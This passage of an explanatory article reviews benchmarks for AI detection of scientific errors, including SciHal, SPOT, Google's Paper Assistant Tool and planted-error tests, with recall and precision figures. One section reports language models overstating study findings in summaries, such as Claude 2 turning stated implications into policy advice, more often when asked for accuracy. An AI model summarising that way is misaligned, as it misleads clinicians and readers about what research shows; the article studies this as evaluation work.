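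The winning team fine-tuned small entailment classifiers on SciHal's training claims, while a team that prompted general language models scored 0.58 on the broad labels. This is some evidence that judges need training on the field's own errors. But every test question also appeared in the training set, which may have favoured the fine-tuned classifiers. There seem to be no results available for 2026 models on SciHal. Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), who ran a later competition, SHROOM-CAP, still describe detection as a "challenging open problem".

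### How a small change overstates a study

Suppose an abstract reports, "Among 240 night-shift nurses, shorter sleep may be linked to higher blood pressure." A summary could overstate this finding by changing only a few words, which makes the overstatement hard to detect.

| Change | Sentence in the summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Among night-shift nurses, shorter sleep is linked to higher blood pressure." | Presents a tentative finding as settled |
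| Population | "Among adults, shorter sleep may be linked to higher blood pressure." | Extends the finding to people outside the study |
| Causal verb | "Among night-shift nurses, shorter sleep may raise blood pressure." | Turns a link into an effect |

A judge can still catch all three sentences by comparing them closely with the abstract, even though none contains a false name or number. But suppose the abstract said that shorter sleep "raises" blood pressure, while the methods section described a single survey that measured both at once. The summary with the causal verb would agree with the abstract and still be unjustified, because stress could cause both short sleep and high blood pressure. To detect this, a judge must have the full paper and know what a single survey can establish. SciHal supplies only abstracts, so it does not test this ability.

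*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found similar changes in real summaries. One abstract said its findings had implications for government communicators. Claude 2's summary turned this into advice that communicators "should consider" more formal designs. This is more than a paraphrase, because a finding can have implications without justifying a particular policy.

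Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. Summaries written under that instruction had 1.90 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The paper describes this as about twice as likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of summaries written without the instruction had such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise the share to 56%. That increase would still matter to a clinician who used the instruction as a safeguard.

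### Errors in the papers themselves

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduce SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in published research, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They started with withdrawn preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in papers. They kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged and that a reader could find without outside data. The final set has 91 errors in 83 papers from 2024 onwards. Of these errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated images and 18 are inconsistent data. The rest involve statistics, materials or experimental design.

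Each model received the text and images of a whole paper and had to list every error with its location. A listed error counted as correct only if its location matched the answer key and GPT-4.1 judged that the model's description and the key's referred to the same error. The last column gives the share of errors found in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Found in four attempts |
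|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |

By these figures, o3 found about 19 errors per run and raised nearly 300 other flags, three to four per paper. Detection also varied by type of error. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

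SPOT counts any flag outside its answer key as false, which could penalise a model for finding errors that nobody had noticed. Experts in mathematics and materials science reviewed flags on a few papers, and only one flag identified a genuine unlisted error, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. An incomplete answer key therefore seems unlikely to explain most of these models' low precision. A stronger model might find more unlisted errors and be penalised more.

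One false alarm shows why comparing passages is not enough. A chemistry paper gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 M (moles per litre), but its procedures used acid at 0.2 M. OpenAI's o3 called this a contradiction, but 0.2 M was the concentration before the chemists added the acid to the mixture, and the lower range was the concentration afterwards. Diluting the acid about 12 to 33 times would reconcile the numbers. The paper did not show this calculation, so a judge had to understand the procedure to see that both numbers could be right.

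A real error may also leave no contradiction in the text. One withdrawn mathematics paper had a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to a section that the gap did not affect. To find the gap, a judge would have to check whether each step followed from the one before.

### Results from 2026 models

Newer models seem much better at finding mathematical errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors. In a single pass, it found 16 (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT works in three steps:

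1. One agent divides the paper into sections and assigns more computation to the difficult ones.
2. Other agents check each section in detail, with the full paper available as context.
3. A final agent combines their reports and searches the web for signs that the reviewers have invented a paper or theorem.

With only 29 errors, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 38% to 72% for Gemini alone and 74% to 96% for PAT. Jayaram and colleagues also compare these results with o3's 21.1% recall on all of SPOT, which includes duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On the 48 errors that a reader could detect without figures, o3's recall was 34.6%. SPOT's original scoring was also stricter than the new test's, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. Some of the improvement therefore comes from easier material and more lenient scoring.

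The newer models may also have learned about some of the errors in training, since the withdrawal notices and PubPeer comments are public. PAT's web search could find the same notices. A test without web access, on errors that authors acknowledged after the model was trained, would avoid both problems.

Jayaram and colleagues do not report PAT's precision on SPOT. The closest evidence comes from trials at two conferences, STOC and ICML, where an earlier version reviewed over 4,700 papers before submission. Among authors who answered a survey, 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. At ICML, 35.4% said it had identified substantive gaps in their theory. The survey received only 857 responses, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply.

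Another test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), used 100 errors planted in ten papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught 52, and Reviewer3, a paid reviewing service, caught 30. The Claude models cost three to eight cents per error caught, so cost is hardly an obstacle. However, nobody had assessed the problems already in the original papers, so the test cannot show how many of the models' other comments were correct.

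Planted errors also need careful selection. *FLAWS* (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors into papers, then filtered the results. For most parts of a paper, fewer than one in ten of GPT-5's valid errors passed the filters.

No 2026 model seems to have a published result on the full SPOT set, so it is unclear whether the improvement in mathematics extends to duplicated images, inconsistent data or faulty experiments. The false-alarm rate of current models on natural errors in papers is also unknown, so a journal editor could not tell from the published recall figures how many correct passages a reviewer would have to recheck for each real error.
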